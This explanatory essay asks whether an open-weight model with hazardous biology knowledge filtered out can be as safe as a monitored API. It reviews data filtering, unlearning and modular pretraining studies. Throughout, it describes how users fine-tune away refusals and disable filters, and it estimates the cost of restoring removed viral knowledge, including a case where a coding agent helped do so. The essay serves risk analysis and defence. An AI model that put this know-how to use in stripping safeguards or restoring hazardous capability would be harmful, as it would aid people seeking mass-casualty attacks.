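# Whether an open-weight model without hazardous knowledge can be as safe as a monitored API

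## The two releases being compared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With most of the best-known commercial models, the developer instead keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet, which the developer can log, screen or refuse. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it permanently loses nearly all the ways to limit misuse that hosting provides. Some researchers and companies hope to compensate by publishing models that lack hazardous knowledge to begin with, so that someone who downloads one and strips its safeguards finds little that would help in an attack. This matters most for high-hazard capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

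### Weights, training and access

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model gains most of its ability in chemistry or virology during this stage.

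Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit a model to a task or change its behavior. In refusal training, one use of fine-tuning, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it mostly does so. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a paper on isolating hazardous knowledge in one part of a model, notes that neither refusal training nor filters remove knowledge from the model. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and then use everything the model learned in pretraining.

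Knowledge removal is any method that leaves a model without hazardous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering deletes hazardous material from the training text before the model learns from it. Unlearning is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send a request to the model and get an answer back while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access between a model that nobody outside the company can use and one that anyone can download: use through an app only, use through an API, and use through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the hosted model. Fine-tuning access makes the distinction between an API and an open release a little less clear, because customers can use it to override the hosted model's guardrails, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues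 (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A deployment counts as a monitored API only if the developer watches customers' training jobs as well as their questions.

### One model, three releases

Suppose a developer has a new model that is strong in biology and was pretrained on text that included detailed virology. The developer can keep all of that knowledge in the model and sell access through a monitored API, or it can produce a version without the hazardous part and publish the weights. Debates about open release tend to compare only these two options.

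The comparison leaves out a third release, an API model that has also had the hazardous knowledge removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes serving separately trained models, with different capabilities, to different users as a gold standard. A post on the same work gives the example of including advanced virology in a deployment for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and excluding it from all others. Training several frontier models would cost too much, so the researchers built a cheaper approximation, GRAM, which confines chosen capabilities to modules that the developer can leave out. They tested it on small models, of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that it had not applied GRAM to any of them or tested it at frontier scale, and that companies today limit access to dual-use capabilities through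 classifiers and refusal training. The third release is therefore technically plausible, but the GRAM results do not yet show that it would work for a frontier product.

It still changes the argument. Going from the full-knowledge API to the open release alters two things at once, what the model knows and who controls it, and a reader who sees only those two cannot tell which change did the work. Put the knowledge-removed API model next to the knowledge-removed open model and the weights are identical. The only difference is that the developer of one can still screen, watch and intervene. On misuse alone, then, the open release can at best tie with its hosted twin. (Tse and colleagues do credit open models with helping defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own infrastructure, but that is a benefit to set against misuse and does not reduce what a misuser can do with the weights.)

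The claim that removing hazardous knowledge makes an open release as safe as an API therefore assumes that the API model still has that knowledge. Developers have a reason to keep it, since vaccine researchers and security teams want it. But if a developer's API customers don't need the virology knowledge, the developer could remove it from the API model too, so it cannot use the dangers of keeping it there as a reason to publish the weights.

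The fourth combination is full knowledge with open weights. A restored copy is a knowledge-removed model that someone has retrained on the missing material. If the retraining succeeds and the copy circulates publicly, it amounts to this fourth combination, even if the developer never chose it.

### Five layers that depend on hosting

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor how people use the model, limit how often they call it, investigate suspicious or abusive behaviour, strengthen the safeguards, cut off a user, or retire the model. Together with the classifiers placed around a hosted model, these powers fall into five layers.

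| Layer | What it does | What happens to it after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Separate models screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones | The user runs the model without them |
| Usage monitoring | The developer reviews logged use, across many requests, to find misuse | The developer has no logs |
| Account bans | The developer shuts out a user whose conduct breaks the rules | The user needs no account |
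| Patching | The developer changes the model or its safeguards after someone finds a weakness | Users may ignore the new version |
| Revocation | The developer withdraws access, from one user or from everyone | Existing copies keep running |

The layers depend on one another. A developer needs monitoring to know whom to ban, and some check on identity to stop that person from opening a new account. A weakness can be patched only after someone notices it, and developers notice some weaknesses in the logs. Subtracting the five layers as though they were independent would therefore understate what hosting adds.

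It is also easy to overstate how safe a monitored API is. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio et al., 2025) recommends layering safeguards because each has flaws: if one fails, another may hold. In the tests it cites, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Some attacks defeat several layers because they are designed to break each in turn. A monitored API therefore carries real misuse risk, and an open release can be as safe without reducing its own risk to zero.

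### What survives a download

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the overview *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* in August 2025. It lists the safeguards that remain available when a model's weights are released and groups them by where they act. Where a safeguard acts largely determines whether someone who downloads the model has to deal with it.

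Model-based measures are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the measures. They include training data curation, such as pretraining data filtering, and fine-tuning designed to resist later tampering, though the Institute reports that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current versions of this fine-tuning. The Institute also counts watermarks in the weights and other ways of tracing a model's ancestry, which can help an investigator afterwards but do not stop anyone from using the model.

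Scaffolding is software around the model that filters inputs and outputs, monitors use, and marks generated content. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and the Institute thinks this is worthwhile because filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers, and save honest companies from building their own. But anyone who downloads the model can switch the filters off, so it is safest to assume that published scaffolding provides no protection against the actors who matter most in a biological or cyber attack.

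The remaining measures are procedural, and most apply before the model is downloaded. The developer can release in stages, check who its early users are, document the model, give auditors full access to the weights, or decide not to publish them. After release, it can take down its own download page and offer a safer replacement, which slows the spread of the old model but does not reverse it.

In what they describe as best guesses, the Institute's safeguards researchers rank training data curation highest for reducing the risk and full-access audits highest for measuring it before the decision to release. An audit does not itself prevent misuse once the weights are out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers only technical safeguards that bear distinctly on open weights and that a user cannot trivially disable. It lists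 data curation, tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluations, staged deployment and ways of tracing models. Evaluations and staged deployment take place before release, and tracing only helps investigators. Data curation and tamper-resistant training are the only two that can still limit misuse after release, because they change what is in the weights.

The safety of the open-weight release depends heavily on knowledge removal. Filtering the training data currently seems to be the stronger way to do this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. But it also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when a user supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool.

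### What it would mean to match

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A risk profile covers both, along with which actors might cause the harm, over what period, and how well anyone can correct it. Tse and colleagues stress that changing how a model is deployed can change its risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine and standard fine-tuning tools, professional teams able to retrain a model fully, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An API developer can try to exclude some of these people, but any of them can download an open-weight model. They can also help each other, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users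 to run. A copy with the hazardous knowledge restored could spread in the same way, so the skill needed to restore the knowledge is a poor guide to how many people end up with it.

Two releases can match in one respect and differ in others, and at least three senses of the word need separating.

In the statistical sense, the two releases are equally safe if they have *equal expected harm*. Expected harm is the sum Σ *pᵢhᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of each kind of harmful event *i* over a fixed period and *hᵢ* is its severity. In a hypothetical example, a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 100 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 both give an expected toll of one death.

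Under *equal worst case*, those two prospects are very different, because the standard compares how much harm the most capable plausible actor could do after removing every safeguard that can be removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international scientific exchange, calls for open-weight models to be assessed on this basis, including for potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. The same test should apply to the API, where the worst case includes theft of the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief who took a full-knowledge model would not need to restore any missing knowledge, so a well-filtered open model could in principle be safer on this measure. The advantage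 is probably smaller than it looks, since an actor able to steal a frontier developer's weights is also among the most likely to be able to restore the knowledge missing from an open model.

*Equal ability to notice and correct a mistake* concerns what happens after the developer turns out to be wrong. Suppose that a flaw in either release gives misusers a 1 per cent chance of a serious success each year. If a host finds and fixes the flaw after one year, the total risk is 1 per cent. If the flaw persists in downloaded copies for ten years, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, even though the two releases looked equal in the first year. Open developers can watch publicly hosted variants of their model and learn from abuse reported on comparable APIs, but Tse and colleagues concede that these signals do not eliminate the difference between the releases.

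Removing hazardous knowledge can lower expected harm and may improve the worst case, but it provides no way to correct problems after release. Whether a low enough chance of harm can make up for this depends partly on whether the chance of harm and the ability to correct problems can be measured on the same scale, which is disputed.

### Why the yardstick is an API

Many release decisions instead rest on marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Thinking Machines applied this test to its Inkling models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, and concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. The test did not require the company to show that publishing Inkling was as safe as hosting it.

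The two tests can give opposite results. A middling model that keeps all its virology knowledge may pass the marginal test because equally capable models are already free to download, yet still be easier to misuse than the same model behind a well-run API. A model far ahead of every open one may fail the marginal test even though its open release is as safe as an API deployment, because the API deployment would add risk too. Under the marginal test, each accepted release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large total.

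For a developer choosing how to release a particular model, the API is the more informative comparison because the developer could actually host the model instead. Existing open models still affect uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with that person's other means. If a comparable model with full knowledge is already available, a misuser whom the API turns away can download it, so both the API's five layers and the removal of knowledge from the new model protect less than they appear to.

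## How hazardous knowledge is kept out of a model or taken out later

To filter its training data, a developer first has to find the hazardous text among hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public account of how to do this. It trained the same model from scratch several times, with different filters and with none, and released the models and the filtering code.

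### Finding the text to remove

The researchers began with 24,453 biology papers collected for WMDP rather than trying to list dangerous facts. WMDP is a public benchmark whose questions are a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, reverse genetics and bioterrorism. Experts wrote these questions to be closely related to hazardous knowledge but harmless in themselves. The researchers call this material biothreat proxy knowledge, and their filter looks for documents that contain it.

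The first stage searches documents for terms on a list. To make the list, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, processed about 15,000 of the papers and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, and a test that dropped terms too common in general biology papers, 6,178 terms remained. Some name particular viruses and cell lines, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", are widely used in ordinary biology. A text search of the main corpus of about 410 million web documents found too few of these terms to flag 91.58 per cent of the documents, which stayed in without further review.

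The version that the researchers call the strong filter discards all of the other 8.42 per cent. Alternatively, a second stage can examine them more closely. For this stage, the researchers used a classifier, a small language model trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, to estimate how likely each flagged document was to contain proxy knowledge. They had some of the labelled papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, since the same knowledge on the web may not look like a journal paper. The filter discarded any document for which the classifier estimated a probability of just over 1 per cent or higher. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the main corpus.

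The full two-stage pipeline used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. Llama used about half of that to write documents for training the classifier.

The filter discards a lot of harmless text. On test documents, the word list caught 98 per cent of those with proxy knowledge, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged actually had any. More than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, a much higher share than on the web, so the proportion of false alarms on web text is presumably higher. The researchers did not measure it, because labelling enough of the corpus would have been too much work, but they concede that it is probably high. The samples in *Deep Ignorance* show that, even with the classifier as a second check, the filter discarded a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament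 that Covid cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It also discarded a review of infectious causes of Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients. Those two are harder to call mistakes, because the filter targets that sort of biomedical text, but a medical user would want a model to have been trained on them.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method, giving a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written set of rules, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches with the share of flagged text that is harmful, and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94 and needed little enough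 compute to run on all the data. But a model trained on data filtered by the two in sequence did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the synthetic documents they used to test the classifiers did not resemble real training text. A classifier's high F1 score is therefore weak evidence about what a model trained on the filtered data will know, and the only way to find out is to train the model.

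Few developers publish that kind of check. Several said publicly in 2025 that they filter training data for harmful content, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. "Filtering" can also mean removing other kinds of content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering that covered personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

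### What the filtered models still know

The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strong filter uses only the word list on all the training data. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then adds the classifier for the last 50 billion, which include a larger share of scientific papers.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
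|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version of WMDP-Bio. The researchers needed two versions because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original. For the multiple-choice version, they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other version presents the options separately. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its answer.

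The filtered models still score 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple-choice questions, but at or barely above chance when the answer options are hidden. Some of the knowledge may have slipped through the filter, or the models may still be able to rule out implausible options. We can't tell which from the scores. Unfamiliarity with exam questions does not seem to explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained.

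Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it is no reason to think that filtering makes models more capable.

Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance* did. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equally large datasets, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on WMDP questions, and the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent. They report this as a 33 per cent reduction because the filter removed a third of the margin over random guessing. By the same measure, the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed between 42 and 50 per cent of the margin on multiple-choice questions, though the two sets of questions differ. Anthropic saw no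 significant loss on prose, code or general knowledge at the filtering threshold it chose.

In both experiments, even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model about the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* models, scores nearly 65 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 43 per cent for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. So both teams showed that filtering can stop a weak model from learning much of a subject, but neither tested it on a model that would otherwise have been good at that subject.

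### Filtering parts of a document

Deleting whole documents also removes useful text, because a page with one hazardous paragraph may have twenty useful ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

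The researchers tested two ways of filtering medical words from the training data. In loss masking, the model still reads the words, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. To find the medical words, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and marked the words that activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to find medical words in the whole corpus.

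They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal brought this down to about one seven-thousandth of the computing actually used, and document filtering to about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with a slight loss in biology under token filtering and none in other subjects. The factor of 7,000 describes only how little medical knowledge the model picked up by the end of pretraining. Someone with medical text to fine-tune on can restore that knowledge with far less computing than the factor might suggest.

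Token filtering also bears on the old objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. But the document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the models were distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

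Even the best classifier tested disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and deliberately adding a few more errors quickly made filtering less effective. More aggressive filtering could compensate, but it also removed more benign text, and only larger models learned enough from what was left.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and offers a plausible explanation. A small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement depends on learning virology, and filtering removes the text that teaches it.

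The trend is encouraging, but it concerns the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, while misuse depends on what the filtered model can do. Both may improve with size while the gap widens, as happened with protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, scoring agreement with laboratory results on a scale where 1 is perfect. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, so the gap widened even though the filtered model improved.

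In the same experiment, filtering at 3 billion parameters lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124 on average, but most of that drop came from one family, the retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was 0.018. A developer who checked only the average would have thought the filter worked on viruses in general.

None of these published comparisons reports a model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The largest language model in the 2026 experiments had 5 billion, and Anthropic described its own only as medium-sized. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that any filter misses. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet established which training content produces which capabilities, so it is unclear what a filter for a frontier model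 should look for.

### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do worse on text chosen for it to forget while doing as well as before on text chosen for it to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, changing the weights so that the model predicts the unwanted text less well. RMU, which Rathi and Radford used for comparison, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern while holding its activity on other text steady. Circuit breaking, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, trains a small set of additional weights in several layers to steer the activity on unwanted text away from its original direction.

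A model can satisfy any of these objectives without losing the knowledge. Only its output or internal activity on the sample texts has to change, and a small alteration that blocks the usual route to the knowledge is enough. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence for this. It fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, and their scores on hazardous knowledge quickly recovered. That text could not have supplied the missing virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Filtered models did not improve at all after the same fine-tuning.

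Rathi and Radford saw something similar with RMU. At first, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models were, so a test at that point would have ranked it as having the least medical knowledge. Under fine-tuning, its performance recovered almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 512 passages from the removed subjects were enough to reverse most of the effect of another method, which trains a model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on unwanted text.

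Reviews of unlearning research are cautious. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that reported success depends on how researchers define the target, which data they retain and whether they test whether the knowledge can be recovered. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes a way to look inside a model for knowledge that its answers no longer reveal, but warns against treating even that as proof of deletion.

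Some hybrid methods look more promising. Rathi and Radford point to earlier work in which researchers trained a fresh model only to imitate the behaviour of an unlearned one. The copy performed like a model trained on benign data alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also ran gradient ascent on medical text at intervals throughout pretraining. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over twenty times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. It was somewhat worse at predicting text they wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved as models grew. Teaching a model falsehoods has worked less well. *Deep Ignorance* found no convincing benefit from mixing corrupted biology papers into the last stage of training, and on some tests the scores for hazardous knowledge rose.

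### A capability that can be cut out

GRAM, the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produces one version of a model with virology knowledge and one without it in a single training run.

Each layer of the network gets a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *mᵢEᵢ*(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core, the other *Eᵢ* are the modules, and each *mᵢ* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When a batch of virology text comes up in training, the core and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text the core always learns, and now and then a random module is on as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without one. Once training is over, deleting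 the virology module gives the version without virology.

The researchers tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Its knowledge was close to that of models trained separately on filtered data, both in the subjects it was supposed to know and in those it was not. It took a fifth as much training as five separate versions would. The modules work in combination, so four of them allow sixteen versions.

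GRAM did better than filtering when some labels were missing, as they always are in practice. The researchers left half the training data unlabelled, then compared each model's ability in the removed subjects with that of a full-knowledge model at different points in its training. The filtered model matched the full-knowledge model at 85 per cent of the way through training, so filtering had achieved little. The GRAM model matched it at 60 per cent. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. The GRAM model still kept considerable ability in the removed subjects, although part of this reflects general language skill that no method would remove.

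The paper suggests that developers could use GRAM for open releases by deleting the sensitive modules before publishing. Switching them off would not be enough, because users could switch them back on. Another concern is that the core, unlike a filtered model, has been exposed to the sensitive text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, it learned from that text about half the time. It resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and a serious attacker could use many more.

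No method of separating training data helps when the hazardous knowledge cannot be separated from useful knowledge. The GRAM researchers acknowledge that this may be the case where a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Because of this overlap, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues for leaving hazardous sentences in the training data with a special marker in front, so that the model learns both the science and which parts of it to refuse. This might suit an API, but for an open release it gives up the main advantage of removal, because the knowledge stays in the weights.

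### What a low score is evidence of

None of these experiments measured uplift. WMDP-Bio measures whether a model can recognise facts. A typical question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Causing mass harm would take much more, including planning, obtaining materials and working out why an experiment failed, and *Deep Ignorance* states that the benchmark does not test such capabilities directly. The other experiments are even further from testing them. Rathi and Radford tested medical knowledge, and the GRAM researchers measured only how well a model predicts the next token of a technical paper.

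A low score is still useful evidence, because a model that does not know basic facts about viral vectors is unlikely, on its own, to be much help to someone working with them. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the papers that supplied the *Deep Ignorance* filter's word list were also used to write the benchmark's questions. The filter in effect targeted the benchmark's material, and it may do less well against hazardous knowledge that neither the source papers nor the questions cover.

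Filtering also addresses only some kinds of harm. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

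Cyber attacks may fall in between, since they draw on specialist knowledge but also on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. The GRAM researchers removed cybersecurity papers and showed that the model became worse at predicting such papers. None of these experiments tested whether a model that programs well but has never read a cybersecurity paper would be much worse at breaking into a computer.

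## What it costs to put the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the material that the developer left out. The model's tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing, skill and time needed to do this successfully. Most experiments report only the computing, as a number of training steps or tokens, because it is the easiest to measure, and the amount needed has turned out to be small.

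### Ten thousand steps for about 50 dollars

*Deep Ignorance* tested its filters by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same 24,453 biology papers used as the starting point for building the filter. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. The paper reports substantial resistance up to that point, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the result, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

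In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of the same attack. Several of them were from the UK AI Security Institute, which had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The original team had needed about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs, so one full run would take close to 10 chip-hours, or 50 dollars at 5 dollars per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars if a suitable dataset is readily available and the person knows how to fine-tune a language model.

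The attack's 10,000 steps are a lot compared with several hundred, but its 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the text on which the model was first trained. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that this is not a very large amount, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Accounts differ somewhat on the state of the models after the attack. *Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as the extent of their resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most that recovery requires. Even if recovery took four times as long, the computing would cost only about $200.

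The comparison with earlier safeguards helps a developer choose between filtering and unlearning. The absolute cost matters more in deciding whether to publish the weights, because it determines whether a misuser can afford the attack. Fifty dollars will stop almost nobody, so if filtering is to justify an open release, most of the protection has to come from the conditions attached to the fifty-dollar estimate, above all the need for data.

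The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expect getting high-quality data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000, so they infer that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant input from experts. Hazardous material could be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which is a fairly harmless substitute. But they don't know how a dataset's effectiveness depends on the effort put into it, and someone seeking to misuse the model may not need a dataset as good as theirs. A year after the Oxford announcement, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

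### Recovery in protein models

Protein models are smaller and cheaper to train than leading language models, so it is practical to repeat an experiment at several sizes. Maiwald and colleagues used five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8 per cent of the sequences.

Besides weakening predictions about mutations, filtering made the largest models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral sequences and at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch. Precision on the latter task fell by 2.8 percentage points. Their ability to fill in non-viral sequences hardly changed, so by these measures the filter worked as intended.

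The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences and recorded when each one matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much compute this took for the sequence-prediction task, which needed the most compute to recover. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the prices assume an H100 chip costs $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Computing needed to catch up | Approximate price |
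|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 1 to 1.50 dollars |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 14 to 15 dollars |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 47 to 79 dollars |

Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they needed more steps to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They may be right, but a hundred times the highest cost in the table would still be under 8,000 dollars.

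Rathi and Radford found that undoing the filter took a smaller share of the original training computing in larger language models. This need not contradict the finding of Maiwald and colleagues, because the two studies measured against different totals. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the computing needed to undo the filter could still rise even as its share of the total fell. In the experiments of Glarou and Jaggi, filtered models needed between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens of medical text to catch up, whether they had 113 million parameters or about a billion. Since each token takes more computing in a larger model, the computing needed to catch up rose roughly in line with size.

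Maiwald and colleagues trained only one protein model for each combination of size and filter, all from one family, and for fewer steps than the models they copied. They suspect that longer training would have made the filter more effective. But they tried only one kind of attack, and think others may need less computing. The computing needed also depended on the virus. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on pathogens on biosecurity control lists took about a third of the computing needed for the slowest group.

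The prices also leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences. That is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, and 80 dollars may be close to the full price. For a language model, the equivalent figure could be a small part of the full price. The filtered protein model also regained part of its lost ability without the missing data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter version on experimental results for non-viral proteins alone restored 63 per cent of what it had lost in predicting viral mutations, measured against the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning.

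### Skill and time

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a small experiment that provides the best evidence on how much skill is needed to restore the knowledge. The experiment used Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Black and other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could restore part of the missing ability, but that had taken an expert several weeks. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, set out to repeat the result with Claude Code, a coding agent, and finished in a weekend for about $760. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused.

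The restoration was partial. The model became much better at predicting the viral sequences it had been trained on, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses could have been due to chance. Lukosiute, an AI engineer rather than a novice, also had published code that did not exist when Black did the earlier work. Righetti and colleagues think the result adds little risk today, because other public models already outperform the altered one. Still, the agent supplied biological and programming knowledge that Lukosiute would otherwise have had to learn or hire someone to provide, and coding agents are improving quickly. A developer who publishes weights now has to consider the agents that will become available while people still have copies.

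If computing is cheap and agents can provide the skill, restricting data is the most promising way to make the knowledge hard to put back. Righetti and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures. They estimate that training it cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 now, but the public database it learned from took decades of scientific work and about $12 billion to build. They and others therefore want controls on the most dangerous pathogen data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it for anonymous use.

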